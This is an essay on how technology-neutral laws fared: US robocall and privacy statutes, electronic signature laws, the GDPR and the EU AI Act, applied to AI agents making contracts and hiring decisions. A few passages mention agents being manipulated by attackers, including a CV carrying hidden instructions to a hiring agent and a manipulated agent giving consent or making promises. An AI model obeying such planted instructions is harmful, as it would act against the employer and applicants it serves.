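In 2014 Facebook sent Noah Duguid several text messages warning him that someone had tried to log in to his account. He had no Facebook account and could not stop the messages, so he sued under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The Act defines an autodialler as equipment that can "store or produce telephone numbers to be called ...", and dial them. Facebook's system automatically texted numbers linked to accounts and did not generate numbers at random or in sequence. Duguid argued that the phrase about the generator applied only to producing numbers, so equipment that simply stored and dialled them was also an autodialler. In *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the phrase applied to storing as well, so Facebook's system was not an autodialler under the Act.

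Justice Sotomayor gave a practical reason besides the grammatical one. Every modern mobile phone can store and dial numbers, so on Duguid's reading an ordinary person could break the law by using speed dial. The Court had to choose between a definition that covered nearly every phone in the country and one that a company could avoid by working from a list. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Limits the TCPA's Definition of Autodialer* notes that the definition had not changed since 1991, despite the spread of smartphones and better telemarketing equipment. Hays and Dickey report in *Seventh Circuit Narrows TCPA Liability for Marketing Texts* (2026) that some states have since passed their own rules to fill the gap.

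The rule on voices has aged much better. In November 2023 the FCC opened an inquiry into how the Act applied to AI, and 26 state attorneys general called for action. In late January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them to stay home during the state's primary. The FCC's chairwoman proposed a ruling about a week later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024). The FCC adopted the ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers* (2024), on 2 February and released it on 8 February.

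The ruling left the statute unchanged. According to Steptoe's *FCC Bans Robocalls Using AI-Generated Voices*, the FCC found that the existing words "encompass current AI technologies that resemble human voices", so callers who use these technologies need consent. The FCC also refused to exempt systems whose makers present them as equivalent to a live agent. Without that refusal, a company could have argued that software able to hold a conversation was no longer the kind of artificial voice Congress had in mind in 1991.

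### How far do the FCC's readings bind?

Companies now have a better chance of successfully challenging the FCC's AI-voice ruling in court. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, that federal trial courts need not follow the FCC's interpretation of the robocall statute when private parties sue each other. Judges must interpret the text themselves, while giving the agency's view "appropriate respect". The decision matters because consumers enforce much of the statute through private lawsuits.

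In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, rejected a 2012 FCC rule that required written consent for automated marketing calls. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) requires only "prior express consent", and the judges held that people can give that aloud. JD Supra's *Fifth Circuit Limits TCPA Prior Express Written Consent Requirements* explains that the FCC's rule formally remains in place and still applies where courts have not rejected it.

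Text messages have divided the courts further. In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, held that people cannot use the Act's do-not-call provision to sue over unwanted marketing texts, because a text is not a "telephone call". The FCC had extended the do-not-call protections to texts in 2024. According to Kelley Drye's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not Calls Under TCPA's DNC Provision*, the judges reasoned that text messaging did not exist when Congress passed the Act. They accepted that the provision probably reached somewhat beyond the telephone calls of 1991, but not to texts. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports that the judges also argued that Congress had amended a different part of the Act in 2018 to mention texts by name, but not this one.

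The Ninth Circuit had gone the other way in January. In *Howard v. Republican National Committee* (2026), it held that a text is a "call" under the Act's rules about artificial and recorded voices. The plaintiff still lost, because the party had texted him a video that played only if he pressed a button, and the majority held that this was not making a call with a recorded voice. Trial courts elsewhere are also divided over whether texts are calls. Fox Rothschild's *Courts Divided Over Whether Text Messages Are Telephone Calls Under TCPA* expects that the Supreme Court will eventually have to decide.

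The AI-voice ruling would probably survive this kind of scrutiny, at least for ordinary telephone calls. Cruder artificial voices already existed in 1991, and a cloned voice is plainly artificial, so a judge could reach the FCC's conclusion from the statute alone. The ruling is less secure when the technology changes how the message arrives. If a campaign texted voters a cloned voice in an audio file they had to tap to play, the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would seem to permit it.

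### Which tests failed, and how long the repairs took

| Dispute | Test that failed | What repaired it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| US broadband | Classification, and fit as a consequence | A court ruling in January 2025 settled the classification | Nearly ten years from the first reclassification |
| Gmail | Coverage | The new category in the 2018 Code, which took effect in December 2020 | Over eight years from the German regulator's request |
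| SkypeOut | None, though coverage was in doubt | The Court of Justice confirmed coverage in June 2019 | Three years from the Belgian fine |
| US autodiallers | Coverage | State laws, in part | No federal repair more than five years after Duguid |
| AI-generated voices | None, though coverage was in doubt | The FCC confirmed coverage in February 2024 | Three months from the start of its inquiry |

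The AI-voice question was quick to answer because the statute described what the listener hears, and that had not changed. The autodialler definition named a part inside the machine that companies later stopped needing. Gmail and broadband were harder because the legal wording described a business arrangement in which one company carried signals and another did something with them, and the internet changed that arrangement.

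The EU legislature created a new category for email and messaging, with lighter duties, whereas the Sixth Circuit could only choose between the two labels Congress wrote in 1996. Neither label came with the limited set of rules the FCC wanted for broadband. Several bills introduced in Congress in 2019 would have provided such rules, imposing basic net neutrality requirements without common-carrier status, but none became law.

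## What happened to electronic signature laws?

Many laws require a signed written document. When people began doing business over computer networks in the 1990s, nobody could be sure that an email or a click would satisfy those laws. Some legislatures gave legal force to signatures made with a particular technology, while others provided only that a signature could not be denied legal force just because it was electronic. Utah had both kinds of law in force at the same time for six years, and the European Union combined elements of both, so electronic signatures allow an unusually direct comparison of the two approaches.

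### Utah picks a technology

In March 1995 Utah became the first US state to pass a digital signature law. A digital signature in this narrow sense relies on public-key cryptography. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, one kept private and the other published. Software computes a signature from the private key and the document. Anyone with the public key can check that the matching private key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the document since.

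That check does not show who holds the private key, so someone has to vouch for the holder. The Utah Act gave this job to "certification authorities", companies or public bodies that the state could license. They issued certificates linking a key to a named person, and online databases called repositories listed the certificates. *Misplaced Priorities*, a law journal article, calls the Act "complex and ambitious". Government Technology's *Digital Signature Law Inked* describes it as a model for the rest of the country.

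The scheme attracted few users. The Utah Legislature's *An Act Relating to Digital Signatures* (2000) made it optional rather than mandatory for the state's corporations division to act as a certification authority. *Erasing the Digital Signature Law* (2005), a blog post about a state senator's plan to repeal the 1995 Act, called repeal "not a bad thing" because nobody was using the law. According to the National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20*, the governor signed the repeal in March 2006 and it took effect that May.

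Public-key cryptography, the technology Utah backed, now protects connections to most websites. The weak point in Utah's approach was probably the requirement that ordinary people obtain certificates before they could sign anything. The 2005 post proposed that Utah issue a digital signature with every driving licence, which would have given most adults one without extra effort.

### Doing the job of paper

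The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) took a different approach in its 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, which countries can adapt into their own statutes. Its main principle, functional equivalence, starts from the purpose of a paper requirement. Writing gives people a record they can consult later, so an electronic record they can consult later satisfies a writing requirement. A signature identifies the signer and shows their approval of the text, so any suitably reliable method of doing both satisfies a signature requirement.

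Ontario's Electronic Commerce Act of 2000 assumed that an electronic document was not "writing" but allowed it to do the same job, according to Slaw's *Prescribing Technology by Law*, a post on a Canadian legal site. Under this approach, a court need not decide whether an electronic document is "writing". The post contrasts a Pennsylvania statute from the 1890s, which declared that typewriting was writing, with Britain's Interpretation Act of 1889, which needed no amendment for the typewriter because it already covered printing, photography and "other modes of representing or reproducing words in a visible form". Even the British wording assumes that people read with their eyes, so it would not obviously cover a voicemail.

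The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for American states, defines an electronic signature as an "electronic sound, symbol, or process" that a person attaches to or associates with a record, intending to sign it. According to the official comments, a voice on an answering machine, a name in an email, a click on "I agree" or one of Utah's digital signatures can qualify. Utah adopted the Uniform Act in 2000, so until 2006 people there could choose between obtaining a certificate and typing their name.

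One neutral rule in the Uniform Act also saved legislatures from amending many laws one at a time. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had found more than 2,500 state laws that required people to keep their cancelled cheques, which made it hard for banks to stop returning them. The Uniform Act allows an electronic copy of the front and back to satisfy any such law.

Congress passed the E-SIGN Act in 2000. Section 101, in the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, sets a general rule that electronic signatures and contracts are valid. A state can replace that rule by adopting the Uniform Act or writing its own alternative. But under section 102, an alternative may not require a specific technology or "accord greater legal status or effect" to one. A new state law modeled on Utah's 1995 law would have had difficulty meeting this neutrality requirement. Some states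 have since passed laws confirming that blockchain records count as electronic records. According to Slaw, many lawyers thought these laws were unnecessary because existing definitions already covered blockchain records.

### Europe's two tiers

The EU's Directive 1999/93/EC aimed to prevent conflicting national laws and created two tiers of signature. In the lower tier, a court could not reject a signature merely because it was electronic. A signature in the higher tier automatically had the same legal effect as a handwritten one, but the signer needed a secure signing device and a "qualified certificate" from a provider that met set standards. The higher tier resembled Utah's scheme, but the Directive did not name public-key cryptography.

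By 2006 all 25 member states had implemented the Directive, but the market for higher-tier signatures had been "much slower to take off than expected", according to Out-Law News. In its press release *Electronic signatures* (2006), the European Commission said that people's reluctance to use signature tools was slowing online trade. It expected electronic identity cards and online tax returns to increase demand. Kelm, in *On the implementation of the 1999 European Directive on electronic signatures*, summarised a study for the Commission that recommended making different systems work together and coordinating national supervision. Better legal wording alone could not have solved those problems, because a certificate is of little use if the recipient's software cannot check it. Low uptake also does not prove that the higher tier was badly designed, since many people needed only the lower one.

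The Directive's definition of a signatory did become outdated. It described a person who "holds the signature creation device", which suits someone with a smart card in a reader. The EU replaced the Directive in 2014 with the eIDAS Regulation, which defines the signatory as a natural person who creates a signature. This definition allows for services that keep the signing key on their own servers and let customers sign remotely. eIDAS also applies directly in every member state and requires each to recognise qualified signatures based on certificates issued in the others.

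A 2024 amendment requires every EU member state to offer a digital identity wallet that lets people make qualified signatures free of charge for private purposes. This resembles Utah's driving-licence idea from nearly twenty years earlier. The EU has kept the higher tier, but has repeatedly had to rebuild the system that makes it usable.

### When software makes the contract

The Uniform Act covers software that acts without supervision. It defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses "independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records", without a person reviewing what it does. Two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the terms. According to the comments, the intention needed to form a contract comes from how people program and use the machine.

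The drafters had fairly simple software in mind. Their examples include an online bookshop that confirms orders automatically and a carmaker whose computer orders parts when stock figures fall within set parameters. They describe an electronic agent as a tool that can act only within its "preset programming". But they foresaw that AI might produce programs able to learn and to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they expected courts to read the definition accordingly.

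Suppose a small office tells its AI agent to reorder twenty boxes of printer paper. The agent misreads the supplier's website and orders twenty pallets, and the supplier's software accepts the order. The definition covers the office's agent, and the two programs have formed a contract. Under the comments, what a tool does is attributed to the person using it, so the order counts as the office's own act.

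The Act is less helpful about the mistake. If the office manager had typed the wrong quantity herself, a special rule might have let her cancel, provided she could show that the website gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She would also have had to report it promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the paper and gain no benefit from it. But the rule covers only errors made by individuals. The comments class a mistake by an electronic agent as a "system error". The ordinary law of mistake applies to it unless the parties had agreed on a security procedure that would have caught it.

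Under that law, the office's best argument is that the supplier had reason to know something was wrong. A salesperson might have questioned an order of twenty pallets for a five-person office, but it is harder to say what a supplier has reason to know when only its software handled the order. The office will probably have to pay unless the supplier agrees to take the paper back. The Act also encourages sellers to add confirmation screens, which help a person who has made a typo, but an agent that has misunderstood the page may confirm the wrong order.

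Calling the software an "agent" does not make it subject to the law that governs human representatives, under which a court would ask whether the buyer had authority to place the order. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents in the common-law sense. It cites Simon Chesterman's argument that agency law stops being useful where the speed, autonomy and opacity of AI cause the most trouble. Treating the software as a tool makes it clear to the supplier who owes the money, but leaves the office with fewer ways to dispute the order.

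### UNCITRAL's second attempt

UNCITRAL returned to the subject in 2024 with its Model Law on Automated Contracting. By then more than 90 countries had enacted the 1996 Model Law, according to UNCITRAL's (2025) guide to the new law. The 2024 law expressly covers systems that can give different outputs for the same input, as most AI agents can. The drafters avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" because these might suggest that software has a will of its own. They also left out functional equivalence because automated contracting does not always have a clear paper counterpart.

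If the parties have agreed how to attribute a system's actions, that agreement governs. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. The office therefore cannot disown the order for the pallets by proving that its agent acted unexpectedly. An optional article would stop the supplier from relying on the order if the office could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the office did not expect it.

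UNCITRAL made the article optional because of concern that it might interfere with national contract law. The article may also help less as people become familiar with agents, because an office that has seen its agent misread quantities will struggle to argue that it could not have expected it to happen again.

The earlier laws were written for parties that each programmed or ran their own system. In the 2024 Model Law, UNCITRAL recognises that a business now often uses an agent that another company designed and operates, but it still attributes the order to the user. The office might recover its money from the software firm, but only under other law.

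EU law has no equivalent general rule. In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg (2026) point out that the E-Commerce Directive requires member states to allow electronic contracts but does not settle who is bound when a fully autonomous system makes one. National laws also differ on the consequences of mistakes. Hacker and Holweg propose an EU regime, possibly optional, that would confirm that contracts made by agents are valid and normally bind whoever deployed the agent.

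They would also prohibit agents from making certain contracts, such as sales of a company's core assets or commitments above a set value, perhaps €1 million, or require extra safeguards for them. For other transactions, they suggest a "traffic light" that shows people what an agent has authority to do, with machine-readable certificates that give other software the same information. They give the example of a Canadian tribunal that held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's misleading information about bereavement fares. Under their scheme, the airline could have signalled that the chatbot could sell ordinary tickets but not grant discounts, and any discount it promised would have had no legal effect.

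The proposal deals well with manipulation, because an attacker who talks an agent into a foolish promise does not change the agent's certificate. It helps less with ordinary errors. An office whose agent mistakenly ordered twenty pallets of paper would still have to pay for them if the order was within the agent's spending limit. An airline could also mark its chatbot as having no authority over anything expensive to get wrong, so consumer law would have to limit how far companies can use the signal to avoid responsibility.

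### Why neutrality was easier here

Technology-neutral signature laws lasted largely because they did little. They barred courts from rejecting a contract merely because it was electronic, which required no testing or supervision, and they left forgery, mistake and authority to the existing rules of contract law. The EU's higher tier of signatures also had to assure strangers that a particular person had signed. That required certificates, secure devices and supervised providers, and the EU had to fix this part of its law.

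Still, the rules on electronic agents do affect risk. An office that must pay for whatever its agent orders has good reason to set a spending limit and check large purchases. A neutral rule can therefore encourage care by deciding who bears a loss, without describing the software.

This works best when the loss falls on someone who can prevent it. Hacker and Holweg distinguish contract law, which mainly deals with risks between the parties, from the AI Act, which deals with harm to other people. A job applicant whom an agent wrongly rejects has no contract with the employer and may never learn of the mistake. The AI Act's high-risk duties are meant to protect that applicant, but companies have to carry them out and regulators have to check them. In this respect the AI Act is closer to the EU's higher tier than to the Uniform Act. The success of neutral signature laws is therefore better evidence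 for the AI Act's broad definition of an AI system than for the duties that come with it.

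## What happened to privacy laws?

Privacy laws demand more of organisations than signature laws do. A company that holds personal data has to keep it secure, answer requests from the people it describes and eventually delete it, even as the company's technology changes. The United States has mostly legislated for one technology or industry at a time, while the European Union has a general law for all personal data. Both have had to deal with technology their drafters had never seen, and European regulators are now applying the general law to AI agents.

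### Email older than 180 days

When Congress passed the Electronic Communications Privacy Act in 1986, people usually dialled in to a provider's computer to download their email, and the provider then deleted its copy. Storage was expensive, so if a message was still there after six months, its owner had probably abandoned it. Congress built that assumption into the law. The police needed a warrant, which meant showing a judge probable cause, to obtain a message stored for 180 days or less. They could obtain older messages with a subpoena, which no judge has to approve, or a court order with a lower standard of proof. In either case they had to notify the customer, but they could postpone the notice.

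Webmail removed the reason for the distinction. Google launched Gmail in 2004 with a gigabyte of free storage and encouraged people to keep everything. A doctor's letter saved for a year now had less protection than an advertisement that arrived yesterday. The Act passed the coverage test because it still applied to email, but it failed on classification because it treated mail that people had deliberately kept as abandoned. Ohm favours specific surveillance laws partly because they lapse as people change technology, but under this one, the police could read more mail without a warrant as people kept more of it.

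In December 2010, the Sixth Circuit held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for the contents of an email, however old it is. The judges compared email with letters and telephone calls, and ruled the Act unconstitutional to the extent that it allowed otherwise. Investigators in the fraud case against Steven Warshak had used a subpoena and a court order, not a warrant, to get about 27,000 of his emails from his internet provider, and they did not tell him for about a year. Prosecutors could still use the emails against him because the investigators had relied on the Act in good faith.

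The ruling bound only four states, but large email providers began to insist on warrants in every state, and the Justice Department accepted this. In 2016 the House of Representatives voted 419–0 to write the warrant requirement into the Act, but the Senate did not pass the bill. The requirement therefore came from the Fourth Amendment, a highly technology-neutral rule from 1791 about "papers, and effects".

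### From video shops to websites

In 1987 a video shop clerk gave a reporter a list of 146 films that Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee, had rented. Outrage in both parties led Congress to pass the Video Privacy Protection Act the following year (Kunzelman, 2026, *Blockbuster-era law governing privacy of video rentals gets a fresh look*). The Act forbids a "video tape service provider" from knowingly disclosing personally identifiable information about a "consumer" (DLA Piper, *Supreme Court to Clarify Meaning of "Consumer" Under VPPA*).

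The drafters of the Video Privacy Protection Act named a technology but also covered similar ones. The Act defines a video tape service provider as anyone in the business of renting, selling or delivering "prerecorded video cassette tapes or similar audio visual materials". In 2012 a federal court in California relied on the last four words to apply the Act to Hulu, a streaming service. Without them, the Act would probably have become obsolete when video shops closed.

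Those words also started an argument about who is in the business of delivering video. Newspapers, retailers and sports leagues now put videos on their websites, and many of these sites use a tracking tool that shows Facebook which pages a visitor opened. A court can award $2,500 to each person whose records a company disclosed, so a class action over a popular website can be worth a great deal. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court to Decide if Newsletter Subscribers are VPPA "Consumers"* (2026) lists three issues that have defined these lawsuits over five years, including which businesses count as video tape service providers and whether cookie data identifies a person.

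The remaining issue, who counts as a consumer, has reached the Supreme Court. Michael Salazar subscribed to an online newsletter from 247Sports.com, a Paramount website, and watched videos on the site. He claims that Paramount disclosed his viewing history to Facebook without his consent. The Act protects subscribers to a provider's "goods or services". Baker Botts' *Supreme Court to Take on Definition of Consumer Under VPPA* explains that the justices must decide whether that phrase covers all of a provider's goods and services or only the audiovisual ones. The Sixth Circuit ruled against Salazar because a newsletter is not audiovisual. The D.C. Circuit reads the Act the same way, while the Second and Seventh Circuits read it more broadly.

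At the hearing on 14 October 2026, Justice Kagan called the statutory language "relatively clear" and told Paramount's lawyer that the company could get consent or stop selling people's private information. Law360's *Justices Appear Wary Of Broad Reach For Video Privacy Law* reported that several justices hesitated to extend the Act and worried about a flood of lawsuits, but Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory*, expected a privacy victory. The Court had not ruled by early December. Its decision may leave open which websites are video tape service providers, because the question it agreed to hear concerns only their customers.

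The Act therefore covers streaming services, but it is not yet clear whether it covers ordinary websites. Its duties have held up better than its coverage. Kagan is right that companies ask for consent every day, although Congress had to amend the Act in January 2013 to let people give consent online and in advance. Oddly, because the Act names only one medium, it protects a list of the films someone has watched but not the books they have read.

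### The database behind the European law

The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 covered personal data in general and named no equipment. Most of its duties fell on the "controller", meaning whoever determines the purposes and means of processing the data. Birnhack's *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law* examines how technology-neutral the Directive was. He reads the law closely for the technology its drafters had in mind, a method he calls reverse engineering, since newer technology often exposes unnoticed assumptions. He found the Directive more neutral than one might expect of a text written in the early 1990s and based on laws from the early 1970s, but its drafters had still pictured a central database run by an identifiable controller. He concludes that purely neutral legislation is largely a myth.

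That picture suited a bank or a tax office. But on the web, millions of people were publishing information about each other, and the Court of Justice had to decide how far the Directive applied to them.

The first important case under the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive was *Lindqvist* (2003). Bodil Lindqvist, who prepared parishioners for confirmation in Sweden, had used her home computer to make web pages about herself and 18 colleagues. She mentioned that one colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time. The European Court of Justice held that this was processing of personal data, and that the reference to the injured foot was sensitive health data. The Directive exempted household activities, but the exemption did not cover Lindqvist's pages because anyone could read them.

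But the Court did not treat the pages as a transfer of data outside the EU, even though people anywhere in the world could open them. The drafters had not provided for the internet in the transfer rules, and applying those rules to every web page would have turned a special regime into a general one. So the judges applied the definition of processing in full but kept the transfer rules close to what the drafters had in mind.

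*Google Spain* (2014) was a harder case. Mario Costeja González had complained to the Spanish data protection authority that a search for his name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about the auction of his property over social security debts. Google had only indexed the notices. The Court's advocate general, who gives the judges an independent opinion, thought that a search engine was not generally the controller of data on other people's pages. The judges disagreed, holding that Google was a controller because it decided why and how it indexed pages. They also held that Google might have to remove links from the results for a person's name if the information was inadequate, irrelevant or out of date.

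Taken literally, the judgment gave Google an impossible task. The Directive banned most processing of data about health, religion or politics unless an exception applied, and no search engine can check every page it indexes for an exception. In 2019 the Court limited a search engine's duty to what falls within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice means responding when someone asks it to remove a link.

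The Directive passed the coverage and classification tests only because judges were willing to stretch the definition of a controller, and they then had to narrow the duties to fit. This left companies uncertain about whether the law applied to them. Google had been running a search engine for well over a decade before it learned for certain that it was a controller, and until then a competent lawyer could have advised it that it was not.

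The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the Directive in May 2018, kept the definition of a controller almost word for word. One of its recitals states that protection should be "technologically neutral" and should not depend on the techniques used.

### How a general rule became the cookie rule

In 2002 the EU adopted a separate rule, in the ePrivacy Directive, on storing information on people's devices or reading information already there. At first, companies had to let people refuse. Since a 2009 amendment, they have needed consent unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the person has asked for. The rule itself does not mention cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a returning browser. In 2019 the Court of Justice held in *Planet49* that a pre-ticked box is not consent, and that the rule applies whether or not the stored information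 is personal data.

The broad wording lets regulators apply the rule to newer tracking techniques, such as reading a device's settings to build a recognisable "fingerprint". Companies, though, treated it as a rule about cookies and complied by putting up banners, which many people click just to make them go away. The rule's coverage is adequate, but its fit is poor because banners, though easy to display, seldom give anyone the informed choice that the legislature wanted.

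In November 2025, the Commission proposed letting people set their preferences once, in software that passes them on to websites. This was part of a Digital Omnibus proposal separate from the one that amended the AI Act. Both the board of Europe's data protection authorities (EDPB) and the EU institutions' own data protection supervisor support simplification but have key concerns about the proposal, according to the EDPB's page *115th Plenary meeting* (2026).

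Consent banners are designed for a person to read, but an agent may now respond to them instead. AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) warns that an agent might consent on its user's behalf in exchange for access to a news site, and that it might do so by mistake or because an attacker has manipulated it. The AEPD does not want organisations to let agents consent automatically without some kind of control.

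### Who is the controller when an agent picks its own tools?

The GDPR clearly passes the coverage test for agents that handle personal data. In July 2026 the CNIL, the French data protection authority, and CIANum, France's council on AI and digital affairs, published a note on agents, *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles*. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The French national data protection authority and the AI and Digital Council* reports that, according to the note, the GDPR applies fully but the existing instruments need adapting. The note also warns that agents weaken people's control over where their personal data goes.

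An employer that uses a hiring agent is the controller, because it decides to process the applications and chooses the agent as a means of doing so. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office expects that some organisations may try to blame the software for errors, and tells them in *Data protection and privacy risks* (January 2026) that they remain responsible.

Other companies may also have a role under data protection law when the agent uses their services. Suppose an application arrives in Polish and the agent sends it to an online translator. The AEPD would ask what role the translator would have if an employee had sent the application by hand. The translator receives personal data to do a job for the employer, so it is a "processor", a company that handles data on a controller's behalf. A service that only tells the agent its opening hours has no such role, provided it cannot link the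 query to a person. An insurer that receives a patient's details from a hospital's agent is a controller in its own right.

This classifies the companies sensibly, but the duties that follow are harder to carry out. The GDPR requires a controller to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees and to have a contract with each. If the agent found the translator a few seconds ago, nobody at the employer has checked it or read its terms. If the translator also keeps the application to train its own model, it would probably become a controller too, because it would be using the data for its own purpose.

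The AEPD suggests that organisations review services in advance and restrict their agents to an approved list. That restriction is reasonable for job applications, but it means the employer can meet the duty only by giving up part of what makes an agent useful. An agent built to search the web for whatever tool it needs could not work this way at all.

Responsibility becomes less clear as more agents are involved. The ICO lists the division of roles along the supply chain among the new risks of agents, and Norton Rose Fulbright notes the French authorities' concern that people may not know whom to approach to enforce their rights. Responsibility is also less clear when the user is a private individual, because the GDPR still exempts purely household activity. After *Lindqvist*, that exemption would probably not protect someone whose agent published details about the neighbours on an open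 website.

### What may an agent remember?

The GDPR's principle of purpose limitation requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use it later in ways incompatible with them. This is fairly easy to follow when a database is built for one job, but an agent with lasting memory may use the same stored data for many jobs, perhaps without anyone knowing in advance which memories will affect which task.

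Suppose a job applicant explains a gap in her CV by mentioning an illness. The company's agent saves a summary, and she does not get the job. Six months later, she writes to the same company as a supplier's sales manager. If the agent keeps everything in one store, her illness could influence how it handles her sales offer, even though nobody decided that it should.

An employer could try to avoid the problem by defining the purpose as "running the office". The ICO warns that organisations may set purposes too broadly, to cover everything an agent could conceivably do, and tells them not to give agents access to information just because it might be useful one day. Some of the people it consulted argued that agents learn and perform better with more context, which is surely true, but the principle would not restrict anything if a purpose could be broad enough to allow everything.

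The AEPD's more practical answer is to divide the agent's memory. The options range from a single store, from which the agent picks whatever it finds relevant, to memory separated by processing activity, case and user, so that an agent dealing with a supplier cannot reach the recruitment file. The authority accepts solutions in between and recommends strict retention periods. It also asks organisations to consider whether an agent that learns from past customer complaints needs to keep the customers' personal data. Often the agent could keep what it learned without that data.

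That advice is sound, and ordinary software engineering can achieve much of it. It works less well when the lesson came from personal data, as when an agent has gradually formed a view of what a good applicant looks like. Errors can also persist. The ICO warns that false information in an agent's memory, including information it made up, may affect many later decisions and spread to other agents. People have a right to have false data about them corrected, but the employer can honour that right only if it can find every copy.

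The AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, and the AEPD values them because they let an organisation trace what an agent did. But they can also subject the employees who use the agent to close surveillance.

This part of the law matters more because, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, the AI Act does not adequately deal with agents that carry personal data between a person's private life and work. The GDPR is the main protection for the applicant who became a sales manager.

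### Which step is the decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented. For the contract and consent exceptions, the GDPR expressly requires safeguards, including a way to get human intervention and to contest the decision.

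The drafters seem to have pictured one decision at an identifiable moment. The Court of Justice took a broader view in December 2023 in the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would have owed the applicant no explanation, and the bank could not have given one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

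This reasoning fits agents fairly well because their work consists of intermediate steps. Suppose the hiring agent ranks 200 applicants and an employee opens only the top ten files. A person chooses whom to interview, but the ranking has already decided the outcome for the other 190. *SCHUFA* involved two separate companies, so a court could distinguish an employer that uses its own agent, but the same concern applies that preparatory steps would escape the rule. Nannini and colleagues list Article 22 among the laws that recruitment agents trigger.

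If it applies, the employer needs one of the exceptions. In guidelines adopted in 2017, European regulators accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need to sift them automatically. Automatic sifting would be much harder to justify for two hundred applications.

Many of an agent's steps will fall outside Article 22. A step qualifies only if it could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a lasting effect on them or, at the extreme, exclude or discriminate against them. The AEPD's example of a step that falls outside is an agent finding events online and sending employees summaries that match their declared interests. Sorting the inbox would not normally qualify either, unless the agent files an application as spam and nobody sees it. The employer may therefore not know that a step qualified until it sees the result.

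Adding a human reviewer does not necessarily solve the problem. The AEPD describes a range of arrangements, from agents that only propose actions for a person to take to agents that act while a person monitors them. After *SCHUFA*, even a proposal may count as the decision if the person nearly always accepts it.

The authority would also want the hiring agent supervised for security reasons. It endorses as a minimum safeguard a "rule of 2", which security engineers first developed for web browsers. Under this rule, an agent should not combine unchecked outside input, access to sensitive information and the power to act without supervision. The hiring agent has all three, and an applicant could hide instructions to it in a CV.

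The UK, by contrast, relaxed some of its restrictions on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, according to Howes Percival's *ICO sounds note of caution on agentic AI*. The ICO still expects organisations to tell people about important automated decisions and let them object.

The GDPR broadly passes the classification test, although it needed the *SCHUFA* ruling, just as the Directive had needed *Google Spain*. Fit is much less certain, and explanations are probably the hardest part. In February 2025 the Court held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that people are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach an automated decision about them. The AEPD points out that an agent may take a different route each time it runs unless its sources, tools and memory are strictly controlled. An employer that kept no usable record therefore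 could not reliably recreate the ranking to find out why an applicant came 140th.

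## Do rules about AI outputs cover what an agent does?

The 1999 American model statute on electronic transactions covers software that can "initiate an action". The EU AI Act, passed 25 years later, describes AI by its outputs. That wording suits a chatbot, but an agent also pays invoices, deletes files and submits forms. It is unclear whether the Act's definition of an AI system covers those actions, and even if it does, the provider and the user may have no obligations to meet.

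### The definition, element by element

The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act into seven elements. The easiest to meet is that the system must be machine-based, which any software is.

An AI system must also operate with "varying levels of autonomy". The Commission excludes only systems that people control entirely by hand. Software that takes a typed question and composes its own answer has enough autonomy. An agent that chooses its own steps clearly does too, even if an employee approves each one.

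The system "may" adapt after deployment, which the Commission takes to mean learning and changing its behaviour in use. Nannini and colleagues count an agent's stored memory as adaptiveness, but the word "may" makes this element optional, so an agent or chatbot with no memory would still qualify. The law firm Bristows therefore overstates the importance of the difference when it suggests that a chatbot may meet only some of the elements while an agent meets them all.

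The system must pursue explicit or implicit objectives. The European Commission describes explicit objectives as goals the developer encodes, such as a score to maximise, and implicit ones as goals people can deduce from the system's behaviour. An office manager's instruction to reorder paper fits neither description well, since she wrote it in ordinary language after the developer had finished building the system. This is a minor problem, because the Act does not specify who must set the objective.

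The inference requirement excludes more software than any other part of the definition. The system must infer from its input how to generate outputs, and one of the Act's recitals excludes programs that only follow rules people wrote. The Commission therefore leaves out database filters, ordinary spreadsheets and traditional chess programs. An agent built on a language model meets the requirement because the model learned from data, but a hand-written script that deletes every file older than a year does not, even though it could destroy the same folder.

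So the definition depends partly on how software reaches a result, not only on what the result is. That makes some sense, because a programmer can read the script and predict what it will delete. It is harder to defend the Commission's suggestion that long-established use can indicate that an optimisation tool does only "basic data processing". That ties the boundary to the age of a technique, which is awkward for a technology-neutral law.

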